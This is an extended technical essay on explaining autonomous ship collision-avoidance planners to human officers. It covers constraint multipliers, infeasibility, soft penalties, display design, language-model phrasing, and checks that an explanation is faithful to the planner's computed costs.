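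Planners that choose from a list have no multipliers, because their choice changes in jumps. Cutting the ferry's safety distance from 1000 to 999 metres would not reduce the cost. The 15-degree turn has a CPA of about 610 metres, so it would avoid the collision cost only if the safety distance fell below that. Increasing the safety distance by 8 metres would put the proposed 30-degree turn inside it. For this kind of planner, the software should report these switching points instead of a rate.

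### When the limits conflict

If the fairway ends at 90 metres instead of 150, the offset must be at least 100 metres to clear the barge but at most 90 to stay in the fairway. No starboard pass is possible, so there is no cost to compare and no multiplier to measure how much relaxing a limit would reduce it. The explanation has to give both limits and the gap between them: "No room to starboard: the barge needs 100 m and the fairway allows 90 m." An officer told only about the barge might try to pass further out, or closer in if told only about the fairway.

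Optimisation researchers call such a group of limits an irreducible infeasible set. The limits in it cannot all hold, but dropping any one makes the rest compatible. A speed limit on the same stretch of water would not belong to the set, because lifting it would not help. Software can find a set by removing each limit in turn. It leaves the limit out if the remaining ones still conflict and puts it back if they don't. Ten limits take ten checks, whereas the search by Brandão and colleagues goes through all 1024 combinations, but it also looks for the best compromise.

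An explanation may need to include more than one conflict. If the fairway also ended 50 metres to port, its edge would rule out a 60-metre pass on that side too, and the officer would need to know about both sides. One of the 29 roboticists who assessed Brandão and colleagues' explanations asked whether users should see one set of constraints to remove or every possible set. Several wanted a drawing of the feasible region. For the barge, a chart could make the conflict obvious by showing the clearance zone overlapping the fairway edge by 10 metres.

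*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis on systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, uses irreducible infeasible sets to explain why a problem has no plan. This is part of model reconciliation, in which the software finds where its model of the problem differs from the person's and corrects the person's. For example, if an officer knows about the barge but not about a temporary restriction that moved the fairway edge from 150 to 90 metres, only the restriction is worth explaining. This requires an accurate model of what the officer believes, which Brandão and colleagues expect to be hard to obtain in motion planning.

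According to the thesis, a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can settle the question in every case. The thesis therefore proposes a separate proof that no plan exists, based on bounded reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach within a set bound. "The planner found no safe trajectory" is a different message from "no safe trajectory exists in the next ten minutes", because after the first the officer still has good reason to look for a way out.

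Long plans can fail at one particular stage. Sarwar and Ray, in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025), look for the sub-problems that every plan must solve. They write the possible paths as strings and find the longest sequence of stages that all the strings share. The software then tests these stages and gives the first infeasible one as the explanation. If every route to a berth passes through a lock that is closed, telling the operator so is much more useful than listing the failed routes. The method is less likely to help in open water, where routes have few stages in common.

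### Limits written as penalties

A planner cannot produce a trajectory when its limits conflict. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) points out that an MPC controller then cannot provide a control input, so an auxiliary controller has to take over. Engineers usually avoid this by softening the limits, which lets the planner break them in exchange for a penalty in its objective function.

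Suppose the barge planner pays $w$ for each metre it goes inside the clearance:

$$\min_y \; y^2 + w\,\max(0,\,100-y)$$

With $w = 150$, the solver stops at 75 metres, because moving further out would increase the rest of the objective by more than it reduced the penalty. With $w = 300$, it stops at 100 metres, as it did with the strict limit. The change occurs at $w = 200$, the multiplier of the strict limit. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives the general result that if this kind of penalty is large enough, the controller behaves as it would with strict limits whenever it can meet them all.

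Quadratic penalties do not have this property. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) describes them as a frequent choice in MPC. With a penalty of $9(100-y)^2$, the ship passes at 90 metres, and any finite weight would leave it slightly inside the clearance.

Once engineers have moved a limit into the cost function, the solver has no constraint to attach a multiplier to. Some planners, such as *BP-MPC* (2023), keep the constraint but add a slack variable, the amount by which the trajectory may fall short of the limit, and penalise the slack. The constraint still has a multiplier, but it may only reproduce the penalty the engineers set. At a penalty of 150 per metre, the ship passes at 75 metres and the multiplier is 150.

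Penalties are common in ship planners. Eriksen and colleagues use them for the zones around other vessels, and add a further penalty inside the collision region of their COLREGs zone so that the planner does not treat every point there as equally bad. As with Johansen and colleagues' grounding penalty, telling the operator that "the ship cannot pass there" would be false, because a penalty discourages the planner from entering an area but does not forbid it.

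Softened limits can also hide a conflict. Suppose the fairway edge is at 90 metres and the planner applies a penalty of 500 per metre inside the barge's clearance and 200 per metre outside the fairway. The best starboard pass is then at 100 metres, which is 10 metres outside the fairway. If the engineers had swapped the two penalties, the best pass would be at 90 metres, 10 metres inside the clearance. Both trajectories have an ordinary-looking objective value, and the planner reports no failure. The software should therefore check the proposal against every original limit and put any breach at the top of the explanation. The controllers that Siang and O'Connor describe rank their limits and give up lower-ranked ones when they conflict, and the display marks the abandoned limits with red dots.

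### Acting before anything is wrong

When the ferry begins its turn, the two vessels are about 3150 metres apart. If both hold course and speed, the other vessel will come inside the safety distance in just over four minutes. The explanation must state the limit, when the ferry would break it, and the assumption behind the forecast: "The other vessel will be within 1000 m in four minutes if both ships hold course and speed."

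The nominal trajectory already provides this information, but it doesn't show why the ferry should turn now rather than in a minute. To explain that, the software has to compare this turn with the same turn made a minute later, which would bring the ferry within the safety distance.

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) addresses the same problem in process control. In one example, a greenhouse is at 22°C, with an upper limit of 25°C. The forecast sunshine would heat it to 28°C three time steps later, so the controller starts cooling it now. LIME, a widely used method for explaining machine learning models, estimates which current inputs influenced an output. It would attribute the cooling to present conditions, such as the current temperature, although the controller is cooling because of the predicted 28°C.

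### Three kinds of evidence

Hierarchical Causal Abduction collects three kinds of evidence about a control action. One is a knowledge graph, which maps physical influences and marks each link with a plus or minus sign. In a greenhouse, for example, solar radiation raises the temperature and ventilation lowers it. The software follows the links forwards from a forecast to the limits at risk, or backwards from a limit to its likely causes. Experts need one to two weeks to build a graph by hand for each application.

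The software also uses multipliers as evidence, treating a limit as active if its multiplier exceeds a small threshold. This works in two of the paper's three applications, a building's heating and cooling system and a chemical process, because their limits are strict. The third application, a greenhouse, has comfort limits that are penalties, so the software has to solve the problem again to identify which one mattered.

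The remaining evidence comes from PCMCI, a statistical method that searches three months of greenhouse records for delayed causal links, such as one between the outdoor temperature and the heating two hours later. If the earlier variable was unusually high or low this time, the software counts that as support. This is odd evidence for a planner's reasons because, as Naagarajan and colleagues state, the controller decides only from the measured state and the forecast available at that moment. A past pattern can make an explanation more plausible to the reader, but it played no part in the calculation.

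The software then tests five hypotheses in a fixed order and makes the first one with enough support the main reason:

1. Safety: a limit is active.
2. Optimisation: more than 70% of the alternatives it tries are infeasible.
3. Prediction: without the action, the system would break a limit later.
4. Economics: the action saves more than 5%.
5. History: more than half of the learned causes are present.

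Each hypothesis also has a confidence value, from 0.95 for safety down to 0.82 for history. These values apply to the type of hypothesis and its evidence, so they don't measure how certain the software is about a particular action.

The fixed order would give an incomplete explanation of the ferry's turn. The safety distance rules out holding course, so the software would give "safety" as the main reason and stop before reaching the economic hypothesis. But half speed would also keep the ferry outside that distance, and the ferry turns instead only because of the penalty on slowing down.

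### Removing a limit and solving again

To check whether a suspected limit caused an action, the software removes the limit and solves the problem again. If the first action changes and the new trajectory breaks the removed limit, the limit was a cause of the original action. The barge's clearance passes this test, because without it the ship would sail straight through the zone. The fairway edge at 150 metres doesn't, because the ship would still pass at 100 metres without it. The test also works for penalties, since it needs no multiplier.

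The test can fail when two limits require the same or nearly the same manoeuvre. Suppose a shoal beside the barge also requires 100 metres of clearance. Removing either limit leaves the other in place, so the ship still passes at 100 metres and the test identifies no cause. If the shoal requires only 95 metres, removing the barge's limit moves the track by 5 metres, and the test identifies only the barge. An officer might then ask the barge to move and find that the ship still needs almost the same detour. To prevent this, the software should also remove limits in pairs and report how far the track moves each time.

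Naagarajan and colleagues describe a related problem, in which redundant limits allow several equally valid sets of multipliers. They estimate that this affects 1–2% of scenarios in which the cost and limits are convex, meaning there are no separate local minima. In a further 3–5%, an active limit has a multiplier of zero, so the threshold misses it. Planners that choose a side to pass on are not convex, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the problems would occur at sea.

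The paper's sample explanation shows how easily a penalty can be misdescribed as a limit. It says that heating keeps the greenhouse above its "minimum safety constraint (18°C)". According to the description of the controller, however, 18°C is the bottom of the comfort range, which the controller enforces by a penalty, and the strict safety limit is 14°C. Without heating, the temperature would fall to 17.5°C, which is uncomfortable for the crop but well above the safety limit. A similar mistake in explaining a ship's manoeuvre could make a preferred clearance look like a strict limit.

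### How often the explanations were right

Naagarajan and colleagues measured answer correctness, which is how closely an explanation matches a human-written reference in meaning and facts. The scores below are for one set of parameters used across all three applications.

| Version | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the knowledge graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
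| Without historical links | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |

The full method beat LIME in every application, and by about 54% in the greenhouse. The paper claims that every kind of evidence is essential, based on the greenhouse results, where removing any one kind lowered the score by 32–37%. The losses were 35–49% in the building but below 4% in the chemical process, which has the most complex chains of causes. There, the score rose slightly without the historical links.

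After the researchers adjusted the multiplier thresholds to each application, correctness on data not used for the adjustment rose to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical process. The paper presents calibration as able to raise correctness from the greenhouse's 0.478 to 0.88, but the greenhouse's comfort limits have no multipliers and so no thresholds to adjust. A ship planner whose limits are written as penalties also lacks these thresholds.

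Some of the other scores are hard to reconcile. The paper reports 0.61 for a version without historical links, 28% below the full system, but the table lists 0.324 for that version and 0.478 for the full system in the greenhouse. The scores presumably come from different set-ups, which makes it difficult to predict what a new installation would achieve.

A language model, GPT-4o, turns the evidence into text. This step evidently influenced which causes the reader saw, although Naagarajan and colleagues maintain that the model affects only the wording. In their test on 67 greenhouse scenarios, the first cause named was correct 90% of the time with GPT-4o and 71% with a fixed template. For the first three causes, the template had higher precision (0.886 compared with 0.612).

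Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. The experts agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy.

The researchers regard low agreement as normal for such ratings, and note that the experts preferred the new method to LIME in 62–68% of direct comparisons, depending on the question. Some disagreement is reasonable for clarity or trust, which are partly matters of taste, but less so for accuracy, because an explanation either identifies the cause or doesn't. If experts cannot agree on whether it does, the human-written references used to score correctness may be unreliable too.

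### A low score for faithfulness

The method scored only 0.312 for "faithfulness" in the greenhouse, while a baseline that analyses how the action responds to small changes scored 1.000. The score is the fraction of statements that the current state or the multipliers support, which is narrower than whether an explanation states what made the planner choose as it did.

Naagarajan and colleagues defend the low score as deliberate. If a forecast of cold weather makes the controller start heating, an explanation that mentions the forecast is correct, but nothing in the current readings supports it. The ferry's explanation would also score low on this measure, because it depends on where the other vessel will be in four minutes.

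Forecasts do not appear to be the main cause of the low score, because methods that describe only the present also score poorly. In the greenhouse, LIME scored 0.086 and SHAP, a similar method, scored 0.048. In the building, where the limits are strict and multipliers count as support, Hierarchical Causal Abduction scored 0.000, although an explanation that correctly named an active limit should have scored above zero.

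The failures listed in the paper further weaken the defence, because the method often omits the forecasts that are supposed to explain its low score. It sometimes describes a preventive action as a reaction to present conditions, and this misattribution reaches 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building. The researchers attribute it to the historical evidence, in which changes in the current state rank above forecasts and there are few examples of rare events.

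The researchers are right that a high faithfulness score proves little. In the building, the baseline again scored 1.000 for faithfulness, but its correctness score was only 0.194, lower than LIME's. A more useful measure would also check each statement against the forecast and predicted trajectory that the controller used.

### What could transfer to a ship

Naagarajan and colleagues suggest that their method extends to trajectory planning, but they did not try it on collision avoidance. The historical evidence looks least suitable for ships, because dangerous encounters are rare and each has different traffic. The method could also be too slow for the ferry, whose planner replans every five seconds. In 16 scenarios, an explanation took 8.3 seconds on average, including 7.1 seconds for the language model. The researchers report that templates reduce the total to under two seconds.

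The re-solve test is more promising, because it needs only the planner and its forecast. For the ferry, the software could remove one vessel at a time and check whether the planner still chooses the turn. A listing planner would not have to repeat its simulations if it had stored each candidate's cost for each vessel. In a crossing with several ships, the officer would learn which ship forced the turn, or that removing any single ship would make no difference because two of them each require it.

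## Putting the explanation in front of the operator

The deciding reason that the software finds is still a number in the planner's units, such as the 56 units of collision risk that the ferry avoids by turning. The software has to convert that number into a measure the officer knows, put it in a sentence, and show the sentence beside the right trajectory while the officer still has time to read it.

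### From a cost to a sentence

Jose and colleagues pair most of their planner's cost components with a measure that navigators already use. The software records these measures while the planner calculates each candidate's costs, so writing the sentence needs no further simulation. The table adds examples for the ferry.

| Cost component | Measure | Example for the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | CPA | 1007 m instead of 200 m |
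| COLREGs compliance | Rule number | Rule 15, on crossing |
| Transition cost | "Transition behaviour" | None |
| Deviation from planned speed | Speed offset | No reduction instead of 6 knots |
| Deviation from planned course | Course offset | 30° instead of 45° |
| Change from previous speed or course | None given | None |

Most officers would need the term "transition behaviour" explained to them. The missing measure for changes of command matters once the ferry has begun its turn, because the main reason to continue may then be to avoid another change. The software would need a phrase for this reason, such as "avoids a second change of course".

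A fixed text template then combines the measure with the two manoeuvres. In invented wording, the comparison with the nominal trajectory might read:

> Turning 30° to starboard instead of holding course: CPA 1007 m instead of 200 m.

For the port turn, assume that the planner's lowest-cost option is 45 degrees at full speed and that the rule penalty is the largest saving:

> Turning 30° to starboard instead of 45° to port: complies with COLREGs Rule 15.

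The port turn would have a CPA of about 1020 metres, slightly more than the starboard turn, so a display that compared only distances would make port look marginally better. But the port turn takes the ferry across the other vessel's bow, which the give-way vessel must avoid under Rule 15 if it can.

A rule number is short and every deck officer knows the rules, but it doesn't show why the planner thinks that this rule applies. If the planner has classed a head-on encounter as a crossing, "complies with Rule 15" looks just as convincing. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, asked seven deck officer students what a display should add to a proposed route. Four wanted to know which rules the system had used and why it considered the manoeuvre correct, for example because of the other ship's type and aspect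 (the angle at which it presents itself). A better sentence for the ferry would therefore be:

> Vessel crossing from starboard, so Rule 15 applies. Turning to port would take us ahead of it.

An officer can check both statements against the chart. The wording in one design that Zhang and colleagues review is harder to check. It gives a rule number and a "compliance score", and the officer has no way of working out the score.

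The main advantage of a template is that it contains only what engineers put in it, so the software cannot add a claim that the planner did not calculate. The officer also soon learns where to find the CPA. But engineers have to foresee each kind of message. The single-reason template cannot express a near tie, two reasons that together decide the choice, or a limit that the proposal breaks, so each of these needs its own wording.

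### Three tracks on a map

A map fills the left side of Jose and colleagues' display, with the proposed trajectory in white, the alternative in orange and the nominal trajectory in faint red. The researchers also made each simulated candidate return to the planned path, so the drawn track does not run off at a constant offset as it would in the original planner.

A table to the right of the map gives the course and speed of all three trajectories at the coming decision point. Each explanation is in a tinted box directly beneath the action it concerns, so the officer can see at once which comparison it belongs to. A second table at the bottom lists what the system has detected about nearby vessels and how it has interpreted that information.

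This arrangement puts the reason close to the numbers it refers to, but further from the ships on the map. If the explanation gives a CPA of 1007 metres, the officer still has to find the vessel it refers to. That is quick with one vessel, but with four it could lead to a mistake. A line on the map between the two ships' predicted positions at their closest point, labelled with the distance, would remove the need to search.

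The layout draws on van de Merwe and colleagues' transparency layers, which present the system's reasoning stage by stage. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, five navigators took part in the workshops that shaped those screens.

### Layers that show what happens next

Madsen and colleagues' transparency layers show different aspects of an operation through labels, diagrams and simulations. In a talk on the work, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) bases the layers on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen. The talk also describes the design process, which follows an international standard. Designers study how people will use the system, specify what those users need, produce a design, evaluate it and revise it until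 it meets the requirements.

The 2023 experiment with students shows why the projection level needs more than a line on a chart. The students imagined they were looking after eight ships from a remote operation centre. When a ship needed attention, they went to a simulated bridge, where they had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre was necessary. The only explanation they got was a suggested route on the electronic chart. An experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance and had deliberately made them worse than they could have been in four of the eight scenarios.

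In one of these, two ships approached from starboard. The planned route passed behind the nearer ship and only then turned to port, to keep further from the other, but the students thought it turned to port and passed ahead of both. The drawn route was accurate, but it didn't show where the other ships would be when the students' own vessel reached each part of it. An operator who misread a route this way could reject a manoeuvre for something it would never do, or approve one without understanding it.

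All seven students asked for a trial function to simulate how the situation would develop. They also proposed an animation on request, with one window showing the suggested manoeuvre and another showing what would happen if the ship did nothing. Three wanted the display to mark which ships the system had taken into account. The simulations in the later layers fit the request for a trial function well.

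Madsen and colleagues tested those layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured awareness with the situation awareness global assessment technique, in which the experimenter pauses the simulation and questions participants about the traffic. The layers did not improve awareness at every level. Even a good animation of what will happen next may do little to help an operator who has overlooked a vessel.

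Unlike the layers, the display of Jose and colleagues gives a reason for rejecting a particular alternative. It also marks each ship's predicted positions with dots, but the officer has to match the ferry's dots with the other vessel's to see where both will be at the same moment. A slider that moves all the ships together would do this for the officer. The two designs work well together, and neither can replace the other, because a simulation shows what each manoeuvre leads to, while a contrastive sentence explains why the planner preferred one. An officer who watches the ferry pass safely behind the other vessel in one window and safely ahead of it in another will still wonder why the planner rejected passing ahead.

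Where to display the explanation is a separate design choice. Madsen and colleagues used the electronic chart in 2023 because navigators know it and it has no radar clutter. Their chart showed other ships from the positions they broadcast, but a kayak usually broadcasts nothing. If the explanation appears on a chart like that, the objects tracked by radar and cameras must appear there too. Otherwise, the officer will read the planner's reasons beside a different picture of the traffic from the one the planner used.

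### Explaining a turn before it begins

Suppose the ferry's turn is still two minutes away. With the five-second forward simulation of Jose and colleagues, the planner keeps choosing the nominal trajectory until the 24th run. It then chooses 30 degrees to starboard, which triggers the explanations. By that point the software has simulated 1,248 trajectories, 52 candidates in each run.

The officer gains two minutes to read and decide, but the forecast can become inaccurate in that time. An error of one knot in the other vessel's speed would put it about 62 metres from its predicted position when the turn is due, far more than the turn's 7-metre margin. By then, the planner might well choose 45 degrees, or a smaller turn than the one the officer read about.

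This is a problem for approval as well as understanding. An officer who approved a 30-degree turn two minutes ago has not necessarily approved one of 45 degrees, which takes the ferry further off its route. The software should repeat the forecast as new traffic data arrive, mark the explanation as provisional until the turn begins, and request approval again if the manoeuvre changes by more than a set amount. It can update the numbers without asking if they change only slightly.

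The trigger also misses some cases. It responds when the planner first adds a course or speed offset, so it produces nothing when the planner holds course throughout, even though an officer may want an explanation then. If the ferry were the stand-on vessel and the give-way vessel kept coming, the officer would want to know whether the planner was holding course because of the rules or had missed the other ship. The trigger also doesn't cover later changes, such as the turn growing from 30 to 45 degrees.

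The moment when an officer starts to worry would be a useful additional trigger, but it varies between officers. *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions* notes that the regulations call for action in "ample time" without clearly defining it, and that the distance at which navigators act is mostly subjective. *Holistic collision avoidance decision support system for watchkeeping deck officers* deals with this by surveying navigators, whose answers define an area around the ship called an arena. The software uses the arena to determine when the officer on watch would probably want to act. Once the officer selects a manoeuvre, the display shows the time window for it.

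A planner could use such an arena to explain its inaction. If another vessel entered the arena and the planner still proposed no change, the software would show a message: "Holding course: we are the stand-on vessel. The other vessel should give way." If the arena were based on the average navigator, the message would come too late for the most cautious officers and unnecessarily early for others, so operators should be able to adjust the arena's size.

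### Permanent, triggered or on request

With a permanent explanation, the operator never has to notice an event or ask a question. They can follow how the planner's reasons develop and learn what it normally does. But the planner produces a new result every five seconds, and text that keeps changing is hard to read. The software would have to keep the same sentence until the manoeuvre or the deciding reason changed, updating only the distances.

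A permanent display also works only if the operator is looking at it. Zhang and colleagues describe a concept in which one person supervises up to six ships in quiet open water and spends about ten minutes of each hour on each. For the other 50 minutes, nobody would read an explanation on the ferry's screen. In this setting an event has to bring the operator to the right ship, as the red flag did for the students, and the explanation should be ready when the operator arrives. But operators come to depend on the trigger, so they can miss events it doesn't detect. If it went off too often, they would also learn to dismiss the message without reading it.

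Showing information only on request suits comparisons that only some officers want, and anything that takes time to watch. Six minutes of traffic played at ten times normal speed takes 36 seconds, more than half of the minute that the students could count on. An animation that started automatically would take up those 36 seconds whether or not the officer needed it. But an operator under pressure may not ask for help even when it would be useful.

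A display can combine the three methods. The tracks and tracked vessels stay on the chart, and the display adds one sentence giving the deciding reason when the planner plans a manoeuvre, changes it or unexpectedly takes no action. The rest of the explanation can appear on request. No experiment has yet compared this combination with alternatives on a ship's bridge, so the argument for it is based on how planners and watchkeeping work.

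### Asking the ship a question

Buttons and menus allow only the questions that designers expected. With a conversational interface, the operator can ask in ordinary words, "Why don't we slow down and let him pass?" Researchers tried this for marine robots before large language models were widely available. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) proposed an interface that combined conversation with graphics to make the operator more aware of what an autonomous system was doing. *Exploring interaction with remote autonomous systems* studied twelve marine scientists and engineers as they used a prototype conversational agent. It points out that conversation leaves the hands free and can deliver key information quickly.

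However, an officer on the bridge has to remember a number they hear, whereas they can look back at one on a screen. Radio calls may also interrupt a spoken answer. A spoken reply should therefore also appear as text and highlight the ships and tracks it refers to.

Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, designed their interface for people on other vessels and at shore stations. They would ask an autonomous ship about its status, decisions and intentions, so its operator would not have to answer by radio. In a ship simulator, the prototype gave coherent answers but proved less trustworthy than a human officer, partly because it had no connection to an autonomy system and some of its answers were wrong. Its speech also lacked natural intonation, and it seemed unable to collaborate.

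The interface gave wrong answers because it had no access to the planner. It could produce a sensible reason for a ship to turn, but it could not report why this ship turned, and better speech would not have fixed that. Connecting it to the planner would create another problem. If the interface tells another vessel that the ferry will pass behind it, that vessel may act on the message, but the planner could choose a different trajectory five seconds later. The operator would need to see what the interface had said, and the planner would need to take it into account.

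### Where a language model can help

*Navigation-GPT* (2025) gives a language model a much larger role. The model is the system's control centre, and after additional training it interprets the situation and recommends manoeuvres intended to comply with the COLREGs. The same model produces both the recommendation and its explanation, and there may be no separate cost comparison against which to check the reasons it gives.

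For the planners discussed here, the language model can have a smaller and safer task, because the planner has already chosen the trajectory. Naagarajan and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o in this way for greenhouse and process control, where it turns evidence from other software into text. For ships, Jose and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use conversational AI to question a proposal in more depth, but they did not build it.

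In such a system, the model would first translate the officer's question into something the planner can test. "Why don't we slow down and let him pass?" becomes a request for the lowest-cost trajectory at reduced speed that passes behind a particular vessel. If "him" could mean either of two ships, the model should prompt the officer to specify which. The planner then looks up the alternative or solves for it, and the model puts the result into words. The following facts must come from the planner and its records.

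| Fact in the answer | Where the software finds it |
|---|---|
| Course, speed and start of the manoeuvre | The chosen trajectory |
| CPA, time to it and the vessel concerned | The simulated tracks |
| Type of encounter and COLREGs rule | The planner's classification |
| What the alternative would do | A listed candidate or a new solution |
| Deciding reason, and whether the choice was close | The stored cost components |
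| Whether a limit is strict or a penalty | The planner's settings |
| Assumed movement of other vessels | The forecast |
| How recent the answer is | The time of the planning round |

Suppose the officer asks, "Can I wait two minutes before turning?" After two minutes on the present course, a 30-degree turn has a CPA of only about 735 metres, well inside the safety distance. A language model might still answer yes, since the closest approach is six minutes away and there is usually time early in an encounter. The model should therefore never estimate an outcome that the planner has not simulated. If there is no time to run the simulation, it should reply that the planner has not tested that option.

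Software can check the numbers in the model's text against the planner's record before the officer sees them. This catches an invented CPA but not an invented reason. For example, in "We are turning to starboard because it keeps a safer distance: 1007 m, compared with 1020 m to port", both distances are correct, but the reason is false because the port turn keeps the greater distance. The software should therefore use a template for the clause that gives the reason, and leave the model to handle the question and the surrounding wording.

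A template alone is probably enough for the first message about a manoeuvre. What the message has to explain is already known, the officer benefits from seeing the same form each time, and there is no wait for a model to write the text. A language model becomes more useful when the officer asks a follow-up question that no button covers, as long as the planner can calculate the answer while there is still time to turn.

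## Checking the explanation against what the planner computed

An officer who reads "Turning to starboard: complies with Rule 15" cannot tell whether the rule affected the choice. Johansen and colleagues' planner may turn the ferry to starboard even when the other vessel is too far away for the rule penalty to apply, because it penalises port offsets more heavily than starboard ones. The explanation would then seem just as sensible but give the wrong reason.

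### Faithful, plausible and right

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it states what made the planner choose as it did. (The 2026 "faithfulness" score for greenhouse control measures something narrower.) Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on language-processing software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The Rule 15 sentence would be plausible but unfaithful. The paper suggests that this combination may be the worst one when someone acts on the explanation, such as a judge who reads why software expects a defendant to reoffend. An officer who has to approve a manoeuvre is in a similar position.

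An explanation can be faithful even when the manoeuvre is poor. Suppose an engineer has set the speed penalty far too high, so the ferry makes a long detour when it should have slowed down. "Keeps speed" is still a faithful explanation, and it is useful because the officer can see what to object to. For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring faithfulness with answers written by people, which tend to describe what the system should have done. If an experienced navigator wrote the reference reasons for the ferry's turns, software could score well by giving good navigational reasons that the planner never used.

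They also reject user performance as a test of faithfulness. In their imaginary example, a program highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer, but it actually picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would do better with this program because the punctuation warns them of errors, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

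Ratings have the same weakness. The four mariners who worked with Jose and colleagues could not compare the sentences with the planner's costs, so their ratings are evidence only that the sentences seemed plausible.

An engineer with the planner's formula and stored costs can check by arithmetic whether an explanation is faithful to what the planner computed, although an officer on watch cannot. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore go too far, at least for a ship planner, when they argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all because anyone who understood the system would not need the explanation. Researchers who study language models cannot check explanations by arithmetic. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they cannot observe the decision process directly and have to use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, so validating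 faithfulness remains an open problem.

### The case for reading the costs

An explanation drawn from a listing planner's stored costs uses the same numbers that produced the choice, so it seems faithful by construction. Jose and colleagues call their framework "post-hoc" because it runs after the planner has found a solution, but unlike many post-hoc methods, it does not rely on guesses about how the system works.

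This is an advantage, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, the weights that some language software gives to different words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

The ferry's software starts from the costs its planner used, but it can introduce an error at each step in turning them into a sentence on the screen. It may have to split a combined cost into parts before it selects a component and translates it into a measure that navigators know. The sentence also describes a trajectory that the planner will reconsider five seconds later. If a planner that solves for a trajectory never tried one side of an obstacle, there are no costs for that side for the software to use.

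### A true reason that decided nothing

Compared with holding course, the ferry's 30-degree turn lowers collision risk by 56 units and the rule penalty by 10, but raises other components by 12. It is therefore true that the turn "complies with the COLREGs". But giving this as the only reason would be unfaithful to what the planner computed, because the turn would still beat holding course by 44 units without any rule penalty.

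The largest-saving rule of Jose and colleagues avoids this mistake here because it reports collision risk. It does less well when several savings are similar in size. If a trajectory saves 10, 9 and 8 on three components and loses 5 on a fourth, it is better by 22 overall, and would still be better by 12 without the largest saving. The accurate explanation is that the trajectory was better on three components.

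A reason can also become unfaithful when the display omits the comparison it depends on. Lower collision risk explains why the ferry turns rather than holding course, but it hardly explains why the ferry turns to starboard rather than to port, because collision risk is only 2 lower to starboard. A box labelled "Reason for manoeuvre: lower collision risk" would wrongly suggest that lower risk explains both choices.

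### Lower cost, smaller distance

Jose and colleagues translate collision risk into the CPA, and describe their measures as directly correlated with how the planner calculates the costs. Correlation is not enough, because the two can move in opposite directions. With typical exponents, the risk factor for passing at distance $d$ after time $t$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d}\right)^4$$

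Take a safety distance of 200 metres, equal relative speeds, and the factor at the CPA. The chosen trajectory passes another vessel at 100 metres in 200 seconds, while the alternative passes it at 120 metres in 60 seconds:

$$R_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{200}{100}\right)^4 = 0.080 \qquad R_{\text{alternative}} = \frac{1}{60}\left(\frac{200}{120}\right)^4 \approx 0.129$$

The chosen trajectory has the lower collision cost although it passes closer, so the explanation "keeps a larger distance" would be false. With these times, it could pass as close as 89 metres and still have the lower cost.

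Relative speed can have the same effect, because the collision cost grows with its square. A trajectory that reduces the relative speed by 20% has a 36% lower collision cost at the same distance and time, so it could pass about 10% closer and still have a lower cost.

To catch these cases, the software should compare the measures as well as the costs before it displays a sentence. If the chosen trajectory is worse on the measure, the sentence should include the quantity that made its cost lower: "Passes at 100 m in 200 s instead of 120 m in 60 s. The planner gives more weight to earlier encounters." An officer may think this a poor reason for passing closer, and should be able to say so.

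Rule numbers in an explanation need similar care. The 2016 planner applies its Rule 15 penalty if, at some predicted moment, the other vessel is close, to starboard, crossing and not overtaking. Because this is a test of geometry, it can penalise lawful behaviour. Suppose the planner counts anything within 1500 metres as close. If the ferry slows to half speed at once, the other vessel crosses about 1320 metres ahead of it. Shortly before that, the other vessel is within 1500 metres and still to starboard, so the penalty applies, even though the ferry may give way by slowing down to let the other vessel pass ahead.

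The 30-degree turn avoids this penalty because the other vessel is still about 2000 metres away when it moves to the ferry's port side. The explanation "Complies with Rule 15, unlike slowing down" would match what the planner computed but misstate the law. "The planner counts slowing down as a breach of Rule 15" is better because it describes the computation accurately and shows the officer a fault in the planner.

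### Splitting a maximum

The original formula of Johansen and colleagues is not a plain sum, because it keeps only the vessel and moment with the highest collision cost and rule penalty combined. In this invented example with two ships, the planner chooses trajectory A:

| Trajectory | First ship: collision + rule | Second ship: collision + rule | Value the planner uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 20 + 0 | 5 + 10 | 20 |
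| B | 18 + 10 | 0 + 0 | 28 |

The obvious way to split these values, taking the highest collision cost and the highest rule penalty separately, gives 20 and 10 for A, and 18 and 10 for B. A is then better on neither component, so the software would find no reason for choosing A, even though the planner preferred it by a wide margin.

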